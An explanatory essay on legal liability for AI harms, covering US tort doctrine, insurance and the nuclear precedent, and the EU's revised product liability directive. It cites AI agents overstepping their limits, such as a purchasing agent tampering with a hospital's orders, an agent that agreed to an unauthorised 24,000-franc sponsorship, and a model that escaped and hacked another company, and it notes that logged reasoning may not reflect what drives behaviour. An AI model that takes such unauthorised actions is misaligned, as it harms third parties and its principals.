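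Weil's case is strongest on the risk of harm. Developers cannot yet reliably predict or control what their models do, so even a careful developer can cause serious harm. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* similarly argues that models are getting better at carrying out cyberattacks while the safeguards on those models remain imperfect. Weil adds that judges in negligence cases rarely consider whether the activity was worth the risk at all, which is also Shavell's main reason for favouring strict liability.

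*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* suggests two routes to strict liability. Judges could apply the label to AI with "unpredictable and uncontrollable properties", or state legislatures could require strict liability for specified harms. Weil accepts that the first route would significantly extend existing doctrine, and that courts applying that doctrine mechanically would probably not take it.

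Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor who co-wrote RAND's 2024 primer *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, raises the most detailed doubts in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. He points out that an activity in common usage cannot be labeled abnormally dangerous under section 20, and he expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many more developers.

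A model that millions of people use is probably in common usage already. Weil could reply that the activity is still rare, since only a handful of companies train frontier models, but the commentary on section 20 treats supplying electricity as common even where a single company does it, because the wires reach most buildings. Under that reasoning, oddly, the developer would escape strict liability because its product had spread so widely. Shavell argued in 2018 that the law should never have limited strict liability to uncommon activities. That is a good reason for legislators to drop the condition, but it would not help a claimant much in court.

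The test also fits misuse badly. It requires that the danger remain even when everyone takes reasonable care, and a user who attacks a clinic takes none. Courts have refused to hold gun sellers strictly liable on similar grounds, because the danger comes from improper use rather than from the sale. But nobody misused the purchasing agent, and its model may run on the developer's own servers. In that case, the developer would seem more like someone who keeps a tiger than someone who sells one.

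Even then, the rule covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. A company that transports dynamite is strictly liable if its cargo explodes, but not if its truck runs over a pedestrian. The patient would therefore have a stronger claim if the court had applied the label because agents escape control, rather than because models can help design viruses. The rule does not cover the hospital's lost revenue or the rejected applicants' lost wages, because neither is physical harm.

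Legislators could apply strict liability only to models with especially dangerous abilities. Ramakrishnan objects that the boundary would be hard to draw. A model that can attack a power grid by itself seems to qualify, but it is less clear whether a model qualifies if it can find flaws in complex software, or in simple software. People who defend software also need these abilities, and a court would end up comparing the risks and benefits of each one, much as it does in a negligence case. This is a strong objection to strict liability for misuse, but it matters less for the purchasing agent, because a rule about what agents do unprompted doesn't require a list of dangerous abilities.

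Liability for misuse would also affect how models answer ordinary questions. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer deciding how freely its model should discuss safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm, it will train the model to refuse too often. A general subsidy for AI's wider benefits wouldn't fix this, because the developer would still save money when the model refused.

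### Could negligence do the same job?

Ramakrishnan would rather improve negligence law than replace it. If a model clearly malfunctioned, for instance by doing something that would be a crime if a person did it, the jury could infer without further evidence that the developer was careless. Courts already allow similar inferences about accidents that ordinarily happen only when someone is careless. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it took reasonable care.

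The patient in the hospital example could then get to a jury based on what the agent did. The hospital might gain even more, because Ramakrishnan would also extend the duty of care to economic and emotional harm when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer. Tampering with a stranger's ordering system would probably qualify, so the hospital could seek its $5 million, which it can't do under the abnormally dangerous activity rule.

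But a developer with excellent tests could still win in court. The reform makes carelessness easier to prove but does little to make developers pay for harm that occurs despite reasonable precautions. If juries inferred carelessness from nearly every malfunction, developers would pay for most of that harm, but the rule would effectively be strict liability.

### Who is the AI's employer?

Anat Lior and others would hold a company liable for its AI as an employer is liable for an employee, so victims would not have to identify a precaution the company failed to take. The Rhode Island bills borrow this idea but set their own conditions for liability. Applying the ordinary rules of vicarious liability to AI would produce stranger results than those conditions.

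An employer is vicariously liable only for wrongs within the scope of the job. In Ramakrishnan's example, an agent goes online to buy party supplies and defrauds someone in an unrelated conversation, which would be hard to call part of its work. If the wholesaler's purchasing agent interfered with the hospital's orders to get more stock, a court might well call that part of its job. If it did so for no reason connected with purchasing, probably nobody would be vicariously liable. The employment analogy therefore works worst for conduct furthest from what anyone wanted.

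It also leaves open who the employer is. The wholesaler gave the agent its task, but only the developer can retrain the model. Ramakrishnan argues that once someone downloads a model and runs it themselves, it no longer acts on its developer's behalf.

Misuse creates another difficulty. Suppose the user got the malicious code by telling the model it was for testing the clinic's defences. If a reasonable person would have believed that, the model did nothing wrong, so the developer would not be vicariously liable. The patient could still sue the developer for its own negligence, perhaps for ignoring warning signs in the user's account. But Ramakrishnan argues that adding vicarious liability would encourage developers to train models to refuse requests instead of checking users' identities, even where identity checks would work better.

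Comparing AI with people will also become harder. If most doctors rely on the same diagnostic model, its error rate will be close to the profession's, so its errors would hardly ever count as negligent when compared with those of doctors. The analogy works best for the hiring tool, but employers are already liable for recruiters who discriminate, so it changes little there.

### Strict liability for the whole system

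David Vladeck, writing in 2014 mainly about self-driving cars, thought that the law's assumptions about people acting on behalf of others no longer hold when machines make their own decisions. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, summarizes him as saying that strict liability might then be the only stable way to allocate losses. Vladeck suggested treating the companies that built the car as a common enterprise, so that a victim wouldn't have to work out whose component had failed. A comparative book edited by Morgan (2023) also focuses more on defects in the system as a whole and on who should carry the risk than on each exchange between person and machine.

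This would help the patient, who may never learn whether the fault lay in the model, the software around it or the wholesaler's settings. It suits cars because one manufacturer assembles the parts, chooses the suppliers and can insure the result. A general-purpose model, however, goes into thousands of systems whose builders the developer may never meet. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a university carelessly fine-tunes a model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. Making the original developer pay for a mistake it had no reason to expect would discourage it from sharing models with universities.

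The approach also needs a definition of the system. If the system includes the user, the developer pays for a user's deliberate attacks, but if it excludes the user, the clinic's patient has to rely on some other rule. The hiring tool is also hard to classify, because its bias may come from the employer's own past decisions, which the vendor used as training data.

### Sorting harms by type of interaction

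Yao keeps strict liability for some cases only, depending on how the user and the AI were working together:

- In pure tool use, the person controls each step. Ordinary product liability applies if the tool is defective.
- In collaboration, either the person sets a goal and the AI chooses how to reach it, or the AI gives advice that the person carries out. Liability depends mostly on fault.
- In autonomous drift, the agent replaces the user's goal with one of its own. The developer is strictly liable for a design that let this happen without checking with the user.

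In one real incident, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. Yao classes this as collaboration because the sponsorship was a means to what Heyneman wanted, though he had not authorised it. The developer could be liable for letting an agent make large commitments without confirmation. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to sign contracts.

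Yao is right that a user's responsibility should shrink as their control does. The proposal also relies on a log of instructions, actions and approvals, which a court can check. If the company that controlled the log failed to keep it properly, the court could hold that against the company.

The categories work less well for strangers, such as the patient. If the purchasing agent was trying to secure stock for the wholesaler when it interfered with the hospital's orders, it chose a bad means to its assigned goal, and the patient's claim would depend mostly on fault. If it had dropped that goal, liability would be strict, even though the patient's injury is the same. The log may not be enough to tell why the agent interfered, since the reasoning a model writes down isn't always what drove its behaviour.

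Yao would also require confirmation before any action that affects third parties, so the patient might win under either category. But even the strict claim requires a defect, which for Yao is the absence of checks. A developer that had installed good checks could therefore argue that its design was sound.

The answers for misuse seem sensible. A user who directs an attack step by step is using a tool and should be liable, while the developer pays only if the tool was defective. With the hiring tool, the category depends on whether a recruiter follows its rankings or the tool rejects people by itself. That distinction may help divide the cost between the employer and the vendor, but it makes no difference to the applicant.

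### Dividing the cost along the supply chain

Legislators must also decide which companies pay for the harms a rule covers. They can look at who could have prevented the harm, who knew about the risk, and who can afford the damages, but these are often different companies. A start-up that builds an agent on another company's model may decide what the agent can access, while the model's developer knows more about how the model fails and has far more money.

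A common economic answer, which Gabison and Xian describe, is to put liability on whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply. They doubt that this is usually the user, who may be unable to recognise or fix a flaw in an agent. Who it is depends on the precaution, though. The wholesaler can't retrain the model, but it can limit the agent's access at almost no cost.

The law could split the cost between businesses by letting the patient collect the full $2 million from the developer, and letting the developer recover a share from any other business whose carelessness contributed. If a court put the wholesaler's share at 25%, the developer would get back $500,000. The patient would have a defendant who can pay, and the wholesaler would still have a reason to supervise its agent. If the wholesaler went bankrupt, the developer would bear the loss, which seems fairer than leaving it with the patient.

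Companies can also divide the cost by contract. Gabison and Xian see this as the best way to allocate the risk once the law has settled who is initially liable. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a strict liability bill that would void contracts requiring others to reimburse a frontier developer, to stop developers from shifting the cost onto their customers. The bill would also ban forced arbitration and liability waivers.

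A complete ban on reimbursement may go too far. If the wholesaler got a lower price by promising to supervise the agent and then failed to do so, it should arguably reimburse the developer. The AI LEAD Act's narrower rule against unreasonable terms could allow that.

Legislators must also define which developers to cover. Ball argues that rules for frontier AI should apply to companies rather than particular models, because developers update their models almost weekly and some computing thresholds missed the first "reasoning" models. A strict liability rule that applied to companies could also cover models they use only internally.

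Product liability generally requires a sale or some other distribution, so it generally wouldn't cover a model that a developer uses only internally. Ramakrishnan notes that a model in internal use has already escaped and hacked into another company. The case for strict liability may be clearest in such incidents, because no customer chose the setting or should have supervised the model, and the developer had the control, knowledge and money.

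### What about openly released models?

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its control over how the model is used. Ball notes that people who have the weights can often remove the safeguards with little computing power, and that the developer usually can't monitor what they do. Strict liability for every resulting harm would make the developer pay for what strangers did with the model. Ramakrishnan cites *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), in which the California Supreme Court doubted that manufacturers could insure against unknowable hazards in other companies' products.

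A full exemption would let a developer avoid liability by giving a dangerous model away. Deciding whether to release the model is also the developer's last good chance to prevent harm, so courts should at least be able to ask whether that decision was reasonable. A workable compromise might apply negligence to the release itself and keep strict liability for large commercial developers when unmodified copies of their models cause harm unprompted. People who modify a model would be liable for their changes.

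The Future of Life Institute's separate product liability bill looks tougher on the original developer. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a product was substantially altered, but the bill's definition of "substantial alteration" leaves out at least some changes that a release would enable. The bill does exclude from liability anyone whose contribution was too remote from the harm.

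Hobbyists need extra protection from strict liability. Product liability ordinarily covers every business in the chain of distribution. Ramakrishnan warns that if courts extended it to non-commercial releases, someone who put a free model into a small app could owe damages for the original developer's mistakes.

### Does strict liability suit a biased hiring tool?

Strict liability would do little for most people who lose out to a biased hiring tool. Under federal law, applicants already don't have to prove that an employer intended to discriminate if its hiring practice disproportionately excludes women, although the employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary. Vendors may also be liable. In 2024, a federal judge in California allowed Derek Mobley, whom employers had rejected for more than 100 jobs, to sue the software company Workday as those employers' agent.

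Causation is much harder to prove. Suppose 50 equally qualified people apply for one job. Each should have a 2% chance, but the hiring tool's bias cuts one woman's chance to 1%. She almost certainly would not have gotten the job anyway, so under the ordinary rules she can't prove that the bias cost her the job, even if the vendor is strictly liable. If the job was worth an extra $50,000 to her and the court compensated her for the lost chance, she would get $500, so few lawyers would take her case on its own.

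The European Parliament has considered strict liability for all high-risk AI, but proving harm from a hiring tool is very different from proving harm from a surgical robot. Rejected applicants would gain more from access to the tool's scoring data, and from a presumption that a tool with proven bias affected their result, than from strict liability. A fixed minimum award like the one in California's SB 243 would also help, particularly if applicants could sue as a group. Ball's certification plan leaves bias to civil rights law by default, which seems the better starting point for hiring.

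## Can liability deter or pay for an AI catastrophe?

Liability can only partly deter or pay for an AI catastrophe. A court could make most frontier developers pay the $7 million lost in the hospital example, but it can't collect more than a company and its insurers have. A large enough catastrophe might also leave no working courts. The main proposals for addressing these limits would charge developers before a catastrophe, through extra damages for near misses, compulsory insurance or government fees. All of them require estimating the chance of an event that has never occurred.

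### When the harm is larger than the company

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell analysed what happens when people or companies can't pay all the damages they owe. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one, because either would take everything they have.

Suppose an AI model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $1 billion. A developer worth $100 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $100 million. It would spend at most $100 million to remove the danger, although removing it would be worth $1 billion to society.

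Shavell found that this problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability, which complicates the case for strict liability. Suppose a $60 million precaution would halve the risk, saving society $500 million in expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer would skip it, because it would reduce the developer's $100 million expected liability by only $50 million. If courts applying negligence required the precaution, the developer would pay for it to avoid the full $100 million. But this works only for precautions that courts know about, and it would not stop a developer from releasing a model that was too dangerous to release.

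How many developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the claim. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considered a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Based on mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could easily have paid it, while many start-ups would probably have gone bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic might have survived by raising more money.

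Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, was surprised to conclude that other problems, such as the race for market share, probably matter more. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to cover accidents. Trout may be right, but a $1 trillion catastrophe would exceed the net assets of every company in Trout's comparison.

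One partial remedy is to make developers cover each other's unpaid damages. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a plan for "shared residual liability", modelled on the associations that pay claims when an American insurer fails. Five developers worth $100 billion each could pay for half of a $1 trillion catastrophe, and each would have a reason to monitor the others. But a careful developer might have to pay for a reckless rival, and a catastrophe would probably reduce the value of all five at once. The pool could also be far too small, since one estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion.

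No system of damages paid afterwards can deal with extinction. The developer's managers would die too, which gives them some reason to be careful, but, as Weil points out, they would not weigh the deaths of eight billion other people as heavily as their own.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil proposes using smaller accidents to collect the damages a developer could not pay after a catastrophe. If an AI system caused harm its developer could pay for, but the incident could have gone much worse, the jury would add punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked.

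The jury would first estimate how much uninsurable harm the developer should have expected when it trained and released the system. It would then spread that sum over the accidents the system was likely to cause for which the developer could pay damages. In the example above, the developer already expects to lose $100 million, so punitive damages have to supply the other $900 million. If the system has a 50% chance of causing one near miss, the punitive award should be $1.8 billion.

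The award would be largest for accidents that share a cause with the feared catastrophe. The hospital example might lead to a large award, because a method that kept the purchasing agent within its instructions might also stop a more capable agent from escaping control. A chatbot's mistake about bereavement fares probably would not. Weil considers this distinction very important, because developers could otherwise learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely.

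The estimates would be extremely sensitive to the odds a jury accepted. In one of Weil's examples, a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of wiping out humanity, so the expected deaths are 100 and about 8,000. At $10 million a life, a figure that American regulators use, the expected harm is $1 billion from the smaller disaster and $80 billion from extinction. If a jury instead believed an expert who put the chance of extinction at 1 in 100 million, the $80 billion would fall to $0.8 billion.

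Weil replies that juries don't need to be accurate in each case, as long as their errors average out. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that developers would learn what to fix from such noisy awards, and suggests that they might invest in better lawyers instead.

The proposal also depends on catastrophes having warning signs. If the system had only a 0.5% chance of causing a near miss, the award would have to be $180 billion, which the $100 billion developer could not pay. This is the same judgment-proof problem the proposal is meant to solve. Weil accepts that the plan works poorly if developers expect near misses to be rare.

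Under existing law, punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, so they are unavailable for ordinary negligence or strict liability. There is also no precedent for basing them on injuries that never happened. Weil argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that courts could change both rules, but not for AI alone, so the changes are more likely to come from legislation.

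Legislation cannot remove the constitutional limits, however. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards far above nine times the compensatory damages would satisfy due process. For the patient's $2 million injury, that suggests a limit of about $18 million, a hundredth of the $1.8 billion award. Courts may also consider potential harm, but in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) the court said this meant potential harm to the claimant, and it barred juries from punishing a defendant directly for harming people outside the case. Nearly all of Weil's award would be for risks to other people. A statute with a clear formula would give developers fairer warning, but the award might still violate due process.

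### Who would insure a catastrophe?

Compulsory insurance would make developers pay for the risk without waiting for a near miss. Few developers would buy enough cover voluntarily. A fair premium for the $1 trillion risk would be $1 billion, and $900 million of that would cover losses that the developer could otherwise leave to its victims.

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that insurance requirements tend to make companies take more care when insurers can observe their precautions, and less when insurers can't.

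Insurers could not cover the whole loss either. Trout estimates that American property and casualty insurers together hold a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, so one $1 trillion catastrophe would use up nearly all of it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists standard conditions for insurability, including that losses be accidental and limited in size. Insurers also rely on most policyholders not having accidents at the same time, but a flaw in one widely used model could affect thousands of businesses in a day.

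Insurers would find it difficult to price even smaller disasters. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose objection Trout discusses, point out that cyber insurers have struggled to judge how risky each company's technology is. They expect AI insurers to rely on crude measures such as a company's size and industry. Trout replies that a crude price would still discourage developers from releasing too much too soon, and that insurers can demand particular safeguards. Cyber insurers, for example, often require customers to use a second login step as well as a password.

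American insurers in the ordinary market are mostly trying to avoid AI risk. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, reported in July that they were preparing to exclude it. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, found 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in August, though that count does not show what share of policies contain one. No "admitted" product, meaning one sold by a state-licensed insurer under state rules, replaced the lost cover. By November, exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, according to Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*.

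Many other policies don't mention AI. Rosanes (2026) warns in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that this silence could lead to disputes over claims. Trout notes that courts tend to read unclear wording in the customer's favour, so silence may be better for victims than a clear exclusion. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers have started to promise AI cover explicitly.

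These exclusions could matter in the hospital example, even though the losses are far from catastrophic. If the wholesaler has few assets and its policy excludes harm "arising out of" AI, the patient could win a $2 million judgment against it and collect very little. The insurer and the wholesaler might also argue over whether the injury arose out of AI or out of poor supervision. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over coverage under the new exclusions.

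Older exclusions already remove most insurance coverage for catastrophes. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. A broad insurance requirement that allowed these exclusions would therefore do little about the largest risks.

Trout instead proposes requiring only the few leading developers to insure, and only against specified catastrophes. Each would need at least $2 billion of cover, with no exclusions for those risks, and could not use an insurance company that it owned outright. Trout's conversations with insurers suggested that the ordinary market would fail at around $500 million, so developers would have to form a jointly owned insurer or the state would make existing insurers share the risk. But $2 billion is only 0.2% of a $1 trillion loss. The main benefit would be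 an institution with money at stake and staff to inspect developers.

Weil would require more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities, and would forbid developers to train or release a model until an insurer agreed to cover it. If none would, the requirement would amount to a ban. Weil sees insurers as a useful check on overconfident developers, but Trout would not consider it a real success if a lack of insurance halted development completely.

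Strict liability in effect makes developers insure their victims. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld 2026) warns that this could raise the cost of insuring people against injury by more than the safety benefits are worth. The objection is strongest when victims pay for the insurance through higher prices, and weaker for victims who did not buy the product, such as the hospital's patient.

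### The nuclear precedent

Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when companies were reluctant to build nuclear power plants that could ruin them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 offered a solution, which Congress has since extended and revised. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes its three layers. Ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. (The government's promise is vaguer than the others, since the act commits Congress to take whatever action is necessary but sets no fixed sum.)

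*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the act caps the industry's liability at the maximum insurance available to it. In exchange, plant operators must waive the defence that they were not at fault in the most serious accidents, so victims don't have to prove fault. The operator's insurance also pays if a supplier is liable, so victims don't have to work out whose component failed.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes copying much of this for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer would be strictly liable up to a cap, would have to carry insurance, and would be the only company victims could sue. If the hospital incident counted as a near miss, the patient would avoid a dispute over fault. But the wholesaler would no longer face a claim, so it would have less reason to supervise the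 agent.

The usual objection to capping liability is that it subsidises the risk. Under a cap of $13.5 billion, the AI industry's expected cost from a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe would be $13.5 million. Taxpayers or victims would bear the other $986.5 million. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) questions whether governments should take on private companies' risks when the public benefit is less clear than for vaccines or renewable energy.

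Trout answers that bankruptcy already caps liability, so victims would be better off with a cap set well above what a developer could pay and backed by compulsory insurance. Trout also argues that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would make developers less active but not more careful. But Trout later estimated that a company can buy at most $20 billion of insurance, which makes such an insured cap difficult to achieve. A $20 billion cap might help the victims of a small start-up, but it would reduce the damages that victims could collect from Alphabet. Less activity may also be good for society if a model's expected harm exceeds its benefits.

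Inspection is the stronger part of the nuclear precedent. Nuclear insurers send engineers to visit plants and adjust premiums according to what the engineers find. The industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, once helped force out a utility's chief executive by telling the utility's board and the federal regulator about warnings that managers had ignored. But the industry founded the institute after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, more than 20 years after Congress passed the act, so insurance alone did not produce it. Federal regulators also licensed and inspected the plants throughout.

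For losses that no insurer can cover, Trout proposes that the government charge developers a fee before each large training run. The government set the equivalent nuclear fee by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed amount, so running the plant more safely didn't reduce the fee. Trout would base the AI fee on a survey of experts, who would be paid for answers that turned out to be more common than respondents had predicted. The payments are meant to reward experts for revealing what they know even when nobody can check the answer. Part of the fee revenue would pay for safety research.

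Because the developer pays in advance, this fee could cover even extinction, which no lawsuit can. It also avoids the limits on punitive damages, since the government would in effect be collecting a tax. But the survey only gathers existing opinions about the risk, so if experts share the same mistake, the fee will be wrong too.

### Liability or regulation?

A regulator can require the $60 million precaution before release, whether the developer is worth $1 billion or $1 trillion. It can also block the release, whereas a court normally acts only after someone has suffered harm.

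It is hard to know what safety regulations should require. Weil argues that neither the government nor the leading developers yet know how to make advanced AI safe, so the law should give the companies a financial reason to find out. If releasing a model carries a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, Weil wants its developer to consider waiting six months for better safety tools, even if no regulation requires the delay. Regulations can also go out of date quickly. A Lawfare article on shared residual liability warns that this could happen to rules that require safety audits only for models above a fixed size.

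Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law mostly as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees, but less than the title suggests. Weil accepts that some safety regulations could be useful, provided they do not displace tort claims. Trout presents insurance as an addition to regulation, partly because regulators could use insurers' research to decide what to require. Shavell similarly thought in 1986 that each remedy for the judgment-proof problem had flaws, so a combination would probably work best.

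The best argument against relying on liability to deter rare, enormous harms is that its effect depends on the developer's own estimate of the risk. A developer worth $100 billion that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion expects to lose $100, whatever the true risk. The most successful developers may underestimate the danger most, because more worried competitors move more slowly. Insurance and government fees partly solve this problem by having someone else price the risk, and regulation solves it by not relying on the developer's estimate.

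That is a reason to add regulation while keeping liability. An Illinois bill would shield developers from negligence claims over critical harms, removing one incentive to prevent those harms without setting a minimum safety standard in its place.

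## How does the European Union assign liability for AI harms?

In the European Union, a company that makes a defective AI system must pay for the injuries the defect causes, even if the company was careful. This rule is part of a revised product liability law, which applies to products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. Only individuals can claim compensation under the law, and only for some kinds of harm, so it would help the patient in the hospital example but not the hospital. In 2025, the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, withdrew a second proposal that would have made it easier to sue over carelessness. Some members of the European Parliament want to revive it.

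### Software becomes a product

The European Union's new rules are in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a directive from 1985. Each of the 27 member states must write these rules into national law and generally may not make them stricter or more lenient.

The directive defines products to include software, whereas American judges are still deciding case by case whether software is a product. In the recitals, the explanatory notes before the articles, the European Union adds that this covers AI systems, including those that customers use over the internet without installing anything.

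Information, however, is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, under the old directive, that a newspaper was not defective even though a reader was injured by following its health column, which said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot could give the same advice. Its developer would compare the advice to the newspaper column, and the victim would reply that the software itself had composed it. The victim seems to have the better argument, since the recitals recognise that software can cause damage just by running, but the new directive is too recent for any court to have decided the question.

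Products already on the market on December 8 stay under the old rules. But under the recitals, a substantially modified product counts as new, even if the modification is only a software update. If a developer changes its model every few weeks, the parties to a lawsuit may first have to argue about which directive applies.

### Who pays, and for what

The main defendant is the manufacturer, meaning anyone who develops a product or sells it under their own name. If a defective component makes the whole product defective, as a flawed model might do to an agent built on it, the victim can sue the makers of both and collect the full amount from either. A business that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it also counts as a manufacturer. That would probably include the university in Ramakrishnan's example, which carelessly fine-tuned someone else's model to diagnose rare diseases.

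When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. This matters for AI because most leading developers are American. The AI Act, the EU's main safety law for AI, already requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative.

The definition of a manufacturer also covers companies that develop a product for their own use. American product liability generally requires a sale or other distribution, but the EU rules can apply to a model that its developer uses only internally. The first use must take place in the EU and in the course of business, so the rules would not cover a model that a Californian company runs only in California.

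Victims can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and loss of data. They no longer bear the first €500 of property damage (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Member states may not cap total liability, which Germany used to cap at €85 million for injuries, and manufacturers cannot use contracts to avoid liability to the injured person.

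The exclusions are just as important:

- property that its owner uses only for work;
- data that someone uses for work, even if they also use it privately;
- pure economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination, unless they result from a kind of damage that the directive covers.

A woman rejected by a biased hiring tool would therefore have no claim under the directive, nor would a company that lost revenue. The justification is that the directive exists to protect people, and businesses can usually protect themselves through contracts and insurance. That is less convincing when a business is harmed by the AI of someone it had no contract with.

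### Why the victim still needs a defect

The directive holds manufacturers liable without fault, but only for harm caused by a defect in the product. The defect requirement excludes injuries such as a finger cut by a sharp kitchen knife, because a knife is supposed to be sharp.

Under EU law, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. This resembles California's consumer-expectation test, which failed in *Harcourt*, the Tesla case, because drivers had no settled expectations. European judges ask what the public is *entitled* to expect, so they can set a standard even for a technology that most people do not understand.

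The court considers all the circumstances, including foreseeable use and misuse, the product's ability to keep learning, and how it interacts with other products. A warning cannot make an unsafe product safe. Releasing a better model does not by itself prove that the older one was defective, which fits with the California Supreme Court's reasoning in *Gilead*.

One recital is especially useful to people suing over AI agents because it says a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. The articles still require a defect, and recitals only help judges interpret the articles. Without that requirement, the recital would come close to imposing strict liability for whatever an agent does unprompted.

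Another factor is whether a product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, failed to do so. Under the Rhode Island bills, the developer of a tumour scanner would owe nothing if the scanner missed a tumour that a radiologist would also have missed. In Europe, the patient could argue that the scanner's purpose was to catch such tumours. The developer could still win if the scanner missed no more tumours than the public was entitled to expect.

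Critics think the defect requirement undermines strict liability. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, Bertolini (2025) argues that the old directive brought fault back "under the guise of strict liability", and that the revision did not fix the basic problem. The criticism has some merit, since the safety people are entitled to expect may be roughly what a reasonable manufacturer can deliver. However, a careful company that releases an unsafe product would still be liable under a product liability claim, even though it would escape a negligence claim.

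### How a victim can prove the case

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. To help, the directive lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. It may require the defendant to compile new documents or to present technical evidence in an understandable form.

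American claimants can already demand a great deal of evidence before trial, but many European courts have traditionally ordered much less disclosure. The law firm Reed Smith's briefing for companies, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), warns that in many member states the new disclosure orders could even reach advice from a company's in-house lawyers.

The court must also presume a defect in any of these situations:

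- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use, as when a glass bottle explodes.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

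Another presumption seems designed for AI. If the defect or the causal link is still excessively difficult to prove after disclosure, for instance because the technology is complex, the claimant only has to show that it is likely. Claimants do not have to explain how the system works or why that makes their case hard to prove.

This helps most in countries where judges normally demand a high degree of probability. It would change less in California, where claimants in civil cases generally need to show only that their claims are more likely true than not. National differences may also remain, since Reed Smith found that the Finnish and Swedish drafts used less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties".

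### Updates and defects that nobody could find

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. That rule made sense for products like lawnmowers, which manufacturers no longer controlled after selling them. Under the new directive, a product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. During that time, the manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by its updates, by the product's continued learning, or by the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe.

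A developer that runs its model on its own servers therefore keeps this responsibility as long as it offers the model. The directive does not require anyone to provide updates, but a company that can fix a dangerous flaw and doesn't will usually have to pay for the resulting harm. This should also weaken companies' incentive, described by Galasso and Luo, to put off redesigning a product while people are suing over it.

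The manufacturer also has a development-risk defence if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, so the defence does not protect a developer that ran the industry's usual tests and missed a problem described in a research paper. If researchers discover the flaw a month after release, while the developer can still update the model, the defence will probably fail from then on.

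For AI, the effect of the defence depends largely on how broadly the court describes the defect, as with foreseeability in negligence. If the court describes it as a tendency to exceed instructions, which is well known, the defence is almost useless to developers. If the court describes it as the exact steps by which one agent went wrong, the defence could excuse developers for many of the accidents that make people want strict liability. Member states can also choose to drop the defence. Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for nearly everything except genetically engineered products.

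### Free and open-source software

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A student who publishes a small fine-tuned model would not be liable under the directive but could be under Rhode Island's H 8052. If a company builds the student's model into a product it sells, the company is liable for the model's defects.

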